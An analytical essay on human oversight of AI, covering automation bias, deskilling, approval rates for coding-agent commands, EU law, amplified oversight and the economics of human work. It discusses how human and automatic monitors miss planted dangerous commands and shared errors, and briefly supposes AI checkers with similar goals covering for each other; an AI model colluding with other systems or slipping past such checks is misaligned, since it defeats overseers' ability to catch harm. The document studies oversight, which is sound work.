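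People switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. So on average they were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but this depended heavily on the citations.

| Did a citation seem to support the AI? | Adopted the AI's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
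|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a citation seemed to support the advice, the physicians were nearly as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think the source supported it. Explanations can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations but didn't help them tell right ones from wrong.

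People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive advice with serious errors inserted, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received advice without the inserted errors. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

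### Who pays for an objection

Accountability can also make reviewers check more carefully, provided they are held accountable for being right. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias.

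Liability can make agreeing with an AI the safer choice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the physician more leniently for following it than for rejecting it. A physician who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to approve the AI's advice whether or not it is good. After examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that such oversight can shift blame onto the person who gave the approval.

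From 2014, software in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on their interview answers and facts such as their age and time out of work. The group determined what help the office could offer, and people in the third group could get very little. The software was supposed to advise, and clerks were allowed to change its decision. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, they did so in 0.58% of cases.

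The clerks may also have made so few changes because the software was almost always right, and only an independent assessment of the same people could rule that out. But the explanations for the clerks' behaviour suggest rubber-stamping. The clerks had little time for each person, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed the result, and tended to regard the software as objective. The lack of time and the fear of supervisors would apply whether or not the software had put someone in the right group. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, on grounds unrelated to the clerks, and the government later abandoned it.

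### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation requires people to step in when it fails but takes away the practice they need to do so. Reviewers who stop doing the work may therefore become less able to judge it.

The best-known medical evidence is about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marked suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 before the system was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The margin of error on this fall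 of six percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5.

The fall is surprisingly large given that the doctors had used the system for only about three months, and it may have had other causes. The patients seen after the system was introduced were slightly younger and more often men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas per patient, the kind that matter most, did not change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could affect how much they found.

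A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

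| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse afterwards than before, but they were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also allows for a moderate decline. The Norwegian trial was planned in advance and followed the same doctors for longer, so it probably deserves more weight than the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. It is plausible that doctors who use AI lose skill, but nobody has established that they do.

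There is better evidence that people may fail to gain skill. Heydari describes a field experiment in which students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did better while they had it, but did worse than students who had never used it once it was taken away. A version that gave guidance designed with teachers largely prevented this later harm. Heydari also points out that loss of skill can make an AI look more useful. If people's scores with AI fall from 90 to 85 while their scores alone fall from 80 to 70, the apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 points to 15, even though people are doing worse both with and without it.

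### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before most commands that could change something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

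Most commands are safe, so 97% could be the right approval rate. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers approved it 86% of the time. The rate was about 83% when the command appeared early in a session and about 95% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. If the testers approved ordinary commands as often as real users did, their approval late in a session raised the odds that a command was safe by only about 2%.

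That comparison combines two groups of people, and the testers had less to lose than real users because the code was not theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the study planted errors, a major strength that most evidence on approval lacks.

It also allows a removal test, which compares auto mode alone with auto mode plus the testers. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

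People pay more attention to some requests than others. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may understand a plan better than a line of shell code, and they normally make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% about how to do it. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one, because the user may have thought of something else they wanted.

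### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI agents often submit their changes to a program for someone else to review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 such reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Reviewers approved the change in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, while requests for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

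Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some explanations other than carelessness for the rise in approvals. The code changes had not become smaller. Approval increased more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The team concludes that reviewers had probably become less careful, because growing trust alone would not explain why reviewers also commented less.

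That last step is doubtful. Reviewers comment on faults, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The code may have improved, since the agents received updates during the year and experienced reviewers may have learned to give them suitable tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, so nobody can calculate how often the reviewers approved bad code. Comments may also be a poor guide to effort. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of reviews, reports that half of the comments were no longer than 11 words and that reviewers differ greatly in what they comment on.

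### Consultants who automated themselves

In the experiments on approval so far, people had to decide whether to accept something, but in ordinary office work such a decision may go unnoticed. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to work out which brand a company should favour and write a memo to its chief executive. About 27% handed the whole job to the model and accepted its work with few or no changes. The researchers call these consultants self-automators because working this way could eventually lead to the automation of their jobs, as one of the researchers told MIT Sloan.

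Another 60%, the "cyborgs", worked back and forth with the model throughout, and 14%, the "centaurs", used it only for selected parts of the job. Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs challenged the model and asked it to check its answers, but it sometimes persuaded them by confidently defending a wrong answer. Asking an AI to check its own work has this weakness. Self-automators wrote the least persuasive memos.

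The consultants chose their own ways of working, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they already knew more. Candelon and colleagues also say that self-automators gained no new skills, but a single task can't show much about how expertise develops over a career. For judging reviewers, the most useful finding may be that different styles can leave the same record. If a cyborg accepts a memo after an hour of argument and a self-automator accepts it at once, both have accepted the final version unchanged.

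### Trust that people have learned

People who approve everything in advance can still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code use let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

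Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. The reasons people gave for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people had stopped catching serious errors, success on those tasks would probably not have risen so much, although better models could have made up for some loss of attention.

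The rise in interruptions could have less flattering explanations. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one, but a user who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if people were no more attentive. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more skilled from the start than those who gave up earlier.

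Learned trust is therefore a reasonable explanation for why experienced users approve so much, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they catch the errors that matter. Anthropic could test this by planting dangerous commands in simulated sessions with experienced users who have turned off approval requests, and counting how often they interrupt in time.

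## What this means for human oversight of AI

Approving an AI system's work is one part of human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop the system. Most people would want oversight to be strictest where AI is most powerful, but that is usually where a person's judgement adds least. The argument that this defeats oversight has four premises:

1. The more capable an AI system is, the more harm its mistakes can do, and the more it needs someone to catch them as it works.
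2. That someone has to be a person.
3. A person can catch a mistake only by judging the case better than the system did.
4. The more capable the system is, the less often a person can do that.

It follows that people are least able to oversee the systems that most need it.

The premise about harm is too strong. Chess engines play far better than any person, and nobody supervises their moves, because a bad move hurts no one. The danger depends on what people let a system do as well as on how capable it is. But people tend to give more capable systems more to do, so the premise holds often enough to matter. The argument also leaves out the option of stopping the system. Someone who cannot do the work may still be able to halt it, provided they can tell when to do so.

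Each of the main remedies depends on a different premise being false. Ben Green wants governments to judge an algorithm before they adopt it, instead of relying on someone to catch its mistakes one at a time. Under institutional alignment, other AI systems do the checking. Machine-checked proof lets people confirm an answer they could never have found. Amplified oversight uses AI to improve people's judgement, so they fall behind AI more slowly.

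### What European law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI for sorting job applicants and AI in medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

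These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to a timeline from the privacy think tank FPF (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

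Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do but not how well they must do it. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command Claude Code proposed, but they approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

EU data protection law instead gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this rule by leaving the last step to a person. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in the SCHUFA case, *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

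The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, applicants could not find out how they had been assessed, because SCHUFA would have no duty to tell them and the bank generally would not know. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

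So European law can treat a decision as automated even if a human signs it. But the court's test is how much the score influences the lender, which doesn't show whether the lender's staff use their own judgment. If the score is very accurate, a loan officer who investigates every application may refuse almost the same people as one who reads only the score. Where the law allows automated decisions, one safeguard is a right to human intervention, but the person who intervenes may also be unable to judge the score.

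### Whether oversight rules make bad systems look safe

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. Some of the policies he examined restrict fully automated decisions, some insist on human discretion, and some require "meaningful" human oversight without defining it. The research he reviews suggests that people usually make results worse when they override an algorithm, and that explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output, so Article 14's emphasis on awareness may achieve little. If people cannot provide the oversight a rule requires, the rule gives false reassurance about systems that governments should fix or abandon.

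One of Green's examples is about criminal sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that changes no sentences, and that a score that does change them has to be good enough to justify its influence. A judge's discretion cannot make the score good enough.

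Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works. Agencies could go ahead only after public review and approval.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about individual overseers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they call the research mixed and point to studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. They also describe a promising design in which the machine offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. A person picks from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case that answer stands. On some tasks, people who could choose only from this set were more accurate. Green treats the limits of human oversight as an open empirical question, which leaves room for such improvements.

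A harder problem for Green is that reviewing an algorithm in advance also requires people to judge a machine. Reviewers have an advantage over someone looking at one case, because a bias that is invisible in any single decision may be obvious across ten thousand. But they cannot see a fault that appears only later, such as when a new benefit attracts applicants unlike those in the old data, so agencies would still need someone to watch the system in use.

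### Control and blame

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. A hospital's delivery robot meets the tracking condition if it gives way to a patient on crutches, as staff would have reason to want. It fails the tracing condition if nobody responsible for it knows what it does when its sensors break.

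Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The robot can respond to the right reasons all night with nobody watching, and having a supervisor at the stop button does not ensure that a machine responds to any of them. It is hard to find out which reasons an advanced AI system responds to, because it might behave well in every situation people have tried and badly in the next.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a human overseer can reliably reduce risk only with the power to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise the danger and know what to do about it (epistemic access), control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. The operators of the Therac-25 could stop the machine but had no information about the dose. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars may be unable to stay attentive if nothing ever happens, which Sterz and colleagues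 count as a lack of self-control. Good intentions are harder to ensure, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could improve overseers' intentions.

For advanced AI, knowledge is likely to be the hardest requirement of human oversight to meet. A company can install a stop button and hire a conscientious person to operate it, but that person won't know when to press it if they can't understand what the system is doing.

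Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. A person who lacks one of them is a poor overseer and usually doesn't deserve the blame when something goes wrong, but may get it anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

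Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him incorrectly. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were partly to blame because they could have checked more thoroughly, but the chief and the companies had decided to put such an unreliable tool into use.

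People may notice when their oversight is only nominal. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

### Using AI to help people check AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested amplified oversight on checking facts in AI-written text, a task people already find difficult. They took 1,918 sentences with reliable accuracy labels from the answers of Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, and gave a verdict. It repeated this process to make 50 attempts per sentence. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the researchers used the most common verdict as the fact-checker's answer and the share of attempts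 that agreed with it as its confidence.

The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdict when it was confident and the people's vote when it was not, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that went to people, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

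$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

The gain is small because people handled only about one sentence in seven. It might be smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

They then gave separate groups of people different kinds of help from the fact-checker. The table shows how accurate individuals were on the 280 hard sentences.

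| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence. This helped them when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Quoted evidence also helped when the AI was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Another group read two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. The arguments made no clear difference, perhaps because people ignored so much text.

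When the people who voted on the hard sentences could see the evidence, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of people without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer made people more accurate on the hard sentences. Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

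Other tasks have proved harder. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Their majority vote was about as accurate when they saw three possible answers from an AI (61.7%) as when they didn't (62.5%). But on the questions that the AI got wrong, the vote's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on detailed plans that really were unsafe, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. Still, the results are worrying for oversight, because people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors while overall accuracy barely changed.

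In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an AI broke questions into smaller parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped with fact-finding and questions about long texts, but not at all with detecting deception. In the deception task, the parts seem to have been about the subject of the conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Fact-checking may suit amplified oversight unusually well because the evidence exists outside the AI. A person can read a quotation from a newspaper and ignore the AI's opinion of it. If the question is whether a model is hiding its intentions, there may be no outside evidence to check.

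### When checking is easier than doing the work

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an AI system reports that a 3-SAT formula has a solution, it can list which variables are true, and anyone can then check whether each clause is satisfied, even without the system's skill. But if the system reports that there is no solution, no known method always makes that answer as easy to check.

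Proof checkers extend this advantage to much of mathematics. As long as the checker has no faults, people can rely on the result without understanding the argument, however capable or dishonest the AI that wrote it. This is the clearest exception to the premise that a person has to be the better judge.

Someone must still confirm that the AI proved the right statement. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than they have. A programmer writes the requirement in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, as "no balance is ever below zero" and represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The AI proves the statement, and Lean rightly accepts the proof. But the statement is true of any program that stores balances this way, even one that lets a customer with £3 withdraw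 £5.

A reader of the statement can notice the problem only if they know both the formal language and what the bank wants. Many mathematicians can compare the formal version of a famous theorem with the one they learned. But the requirements for new software may run to thousands of lines, and some may be unwritten and known only to the staff who will use it.

Most work that needs oversight has no formal specification, because people do not agree on exactly what makes a hiring decision fair or a treatment plan wise. Checking work can also be harder than producing it. A reviewer has to search all of a large program for a flaw that someone could deliberately hide in one place.

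### AI systems that check one another

In the main method for training AI to behave well, people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, in which AI systems with distinct roles and values would check one another, as the branches of a government do. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might assess whether another branch's risk scores meet constitutional standards.

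There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of checking better than people. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. An AI auditor could also examine every hiring decision a company makes, while human inspectors would have time to check only a sample.

But someone has to set the roles. Suppose the labour department's AI reports a company only if it hires women at less than half the rate of men. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a stricter one would catch more companies. Somebody also has to decide which model does the audit, which records it can see, and what happens when it finds a problem. If the company could make these choices, the audit would be worthless however good the model was. Evans and colleagues want people to remain in the loop, but they don't say who should decide these things.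 Public officials could do so even if they couldn't do the audit themselves, just as a parliament can set up a court without knowing how to try a case.

Even well-designed roles give little protection if the systems share errors. Suppose one checker misses a share $p$ of harmful outputs, another misses a share $q$, and the correlation between their misses is $\phi$. The share that both miss is

$$pq+\phi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

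*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports an error correlation of 0.60 between two AI models and about 0.41 between people and a model. These figures come from question answering rather than auditing, but they can illustrate the effect. The first checker in the table is an AI system that misses 10% of harmful outputs.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Error correlation | Both miss |
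|---|---|---|---|
| AI with unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| AI with typical shared errors | 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Person as good as the AI | 10% | 0.41 | 4.7% |
| Less accurate person | 30% | 0.41 | 8.6% |

With typical shared errors, a second AI catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their errors were independent. An equally accurate person would catch about half. But a person who misses 30% of harmful outputs would add less than the second AI, even though the person's mistakes overlap less with the first AI's. Buying AI systems from different companies may not prevent shared errors, because the correlation of 0.60 was between a model from Anthropic and one from Google.

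The formula also assumes that any mistakes the checkers make are honest. Courts and ministries check each other partly because their members have different interests. Two AI systems with similar training might have similar goals, and if those goals conflicted with people's, the systems could cover for each other.

### How to test an overseer

An organisation can test whether its overseers make a difference, although Article 14 does not specify such a test. The most direct method is to plant errors and compare the overseer's approval rates for planted errors and for sound work. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to baggage scans.

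The test needs many planted errors. An overseer who misses one error in seven still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row, so a perfect score on 20 planted errors is weak evidence that the overseer rarely misses any. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 catches in a row. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, a realistic test might plant only one in every hundred items, so the overseer would have to review 5,900 items. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, but a very capable system's most dangerous errors may be ones that nobody has thought of planting.

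Counting right and wrong overrulings avoids this problem because it uses real cases. The organisation records what the AI proposed, what the overseer decided, and who turned out to be right. But sometimes it cannot learn who was right. A bank can find out whether a customer repays a loan that an officer granted despite a low score, but not whether a customer refused despite a high score would have repaid. Jain and colleagues also expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI catches up with the experts who provide them. And a simple count treats all errors alike, so an overseer who raised ten false alarms and prevented one death would score badly.

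The last test is to remove the overseer's influence and see whether the results get worse. If the organisation keeps the AI's original outputs, it can compare them with the final versions after review. It should also try a second AI model in the overseer's place, since a person who improves on one model's work may add nothing to the work of two models together. The organisation cannot tell from saved outputs whether developers take more care because they expect a review. To find out, it would have to drop the review for some randomly chosen low-risk work and compare the results over several months.

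An overseer who makes no difference in these tests might still be the right person to hear appeals or decide when to shut the system down. But the organisation should not count that person's approval as a safeguard or blame them for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

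## Whether a human role can last as AI keeps improving

A person who improves an AI system's work today may add nothing to the work of the next version. There are several arguments that people will keep an important role however good AI becomes. Most come from economics, and the best known starts with the work that machines leave undone.

### People as the bottleneck

Suppose a firm takes 100 days to design a bridge. Machines learn to do 95 days of that work 100 times faster, but engineers must still do the other five days' work at their old speed. The machines' part now takes 0.95 days, so a design takes 5.95 days and the firm works about 17 times faster than before:

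$$\frac{1}{0.05+0.95/100}\approx 16.8$$

Even if the machines were infinitely fast, the engineers' work would still take five days, so the firm can never become more than 20 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The engineers' part used to take 5% of the time and now takes 84%. If they halved the time it takes, the firm would be 29 times faster than at the start, whereas doubling the machines' speed again would make it only 18 times faster. Good engineers are therefore worth much more to the firm than they were, but the delay in their part is also the best reason to replace them. A rival whose machines also did the engineers' part 100 times faster would finish a design in one day instead of six. Even if its machines did that part only ten times faster, the rival would finish in a day and a half.

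Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the American economy. If $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, total output in their model is

$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it below 1, which makes every task a "weak link": with unlimited amounts of every other task, output would still only equal the amount of the scarcest one. (The bridge calculation is the case $\sigma = 1/2$, with each task weighted by its share of the work.)

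In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of American business. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation was fast, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back output. These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

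Their account of the past is less comforting for workers. Weak links slow growth, but most growth has come from automating tasks where people were the weak link. The gain from automation came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while people and machines kept improving at their actual rates, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

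The bottleneck argument assumes that machines cannot learn the remaining tasks, at least not soon. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines equally at every task, whereas real inventors have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues also expect pressure to automate any cognitive tasks that still need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, mentions deciding what hypothesis to test as one of these tasks, but AI has already begun to choose experiments more efficiently than experts do. Disagreement over how much bottlenecks matter may explain much of the wider disagreement among forecasters. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy,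 and less over how fast AI will progress.

A related model, the O-ring model, concerns quality instead of speed. It describes jobs in which one bad part spoils the whole. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer named the model in 1993 after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers who hand one task to a machine can spend more time on the others.

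Suppose a caterer has ten hours to cook for a wedding and run the service. The quality of each task is the share of the ten hours she gives it, and the wedding's score is the two qualities multiplied together. With five hours on each, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that cooks at 0.4 is worse than she is, but it lets her spend all ten hours on the service, which raises the score to 0.4. The service also becomes harder to automate. When she did both tasks, a machine that ran the service at 0.3 would have been an improvement, because she could have spent all her time cooking. Now a machine would have to match the quality she reaches with all ten hours. This is why workers' pay can rise while automation is only partial, and why Gans and Goldfarb think that forecasts that simply add up the tasks a machine could do overstate the number of jobs at risk.

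But because the success rates of the steps multiply, a person's errors also lower the whole job's success rate more as the machines doing the other steps improve. Suppose a job requires 20 correct steps, and a person gets one of them right 97% of the time. If machines get each step right 90% of the time, the job succeeds in 13.1% of cases with the person and 12.2% with machines alone. If machines get each step right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds in 95.2% of cases with the person and 98.0% with machines alone.

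### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. People who expect human work to last often apply this argument to a person and an AI system that can do the same tasks, such as writing letters or drawing designs.

| | Letters per hour | Designs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 60 |
| Person | 6 | 1 |

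Suppose an AI takes a minute to write a letter or draw a design, while a person takes ten minutes to write a letter and an hour to draw a design. The AI is better at both. But if the person spends an hour writing six letters, the AI saves six minutes, in which it can draw six designs. The person could have drawn only one in that hour, so it makes sense for them to write the letters. An employer could pay them as much as six designs are worth for that hour, and drawing those designs themselves would have taken them six hours.

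An AI gains from having a person write its letters only if its time is scarce, because saving an idle machine's time is worth nothing. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin) discusses a common comparison of people in a world of advanced AI to ants in ours. An AI with more valuable uses for its time might trade even with ants. However, the trade must also save the AI more time than it takes. If the AI needs seven minutes to explain and correct letters it could write faster, it will write them itself. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparative advantage can fail to predict who does a step when AI carries out several in a row. In its data, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the step next to it.

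Even if the trade works perfectly, the person may hardly matter. An hour of their work replaces six minutes of AI time, so nobody will pay more for it than those six minutes cost. The person produces 9% of the letters and designs (6 of every 66) alongside one AI system, but only 0.01% alongside a thousand, even though they still have a job.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a general version of this. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can replicate any kind of work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. If there are $H$ people, replacing each would take $c$ units of computing, and the economy has $Q$ units in total, then labour's share of income is at most

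$$\frac{cH}{Q+cH}$$

This approaches zero as $Q$ grows. (In the full model, $c$ differs between skills.)

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for an economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. People and AI cannot each take different kinds of bottleneck work, as Ricardo's example might suggest, because the kinds left to people would not expand and would hold back growth. Machines therefore eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

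Before this change, output depends on human work multiplied by computing, so an economy without people produces nothing. Afterwards the two are added together, so computing can produce output without people. Restrepo writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," which applies the removal test for contribution to the whole workforce.

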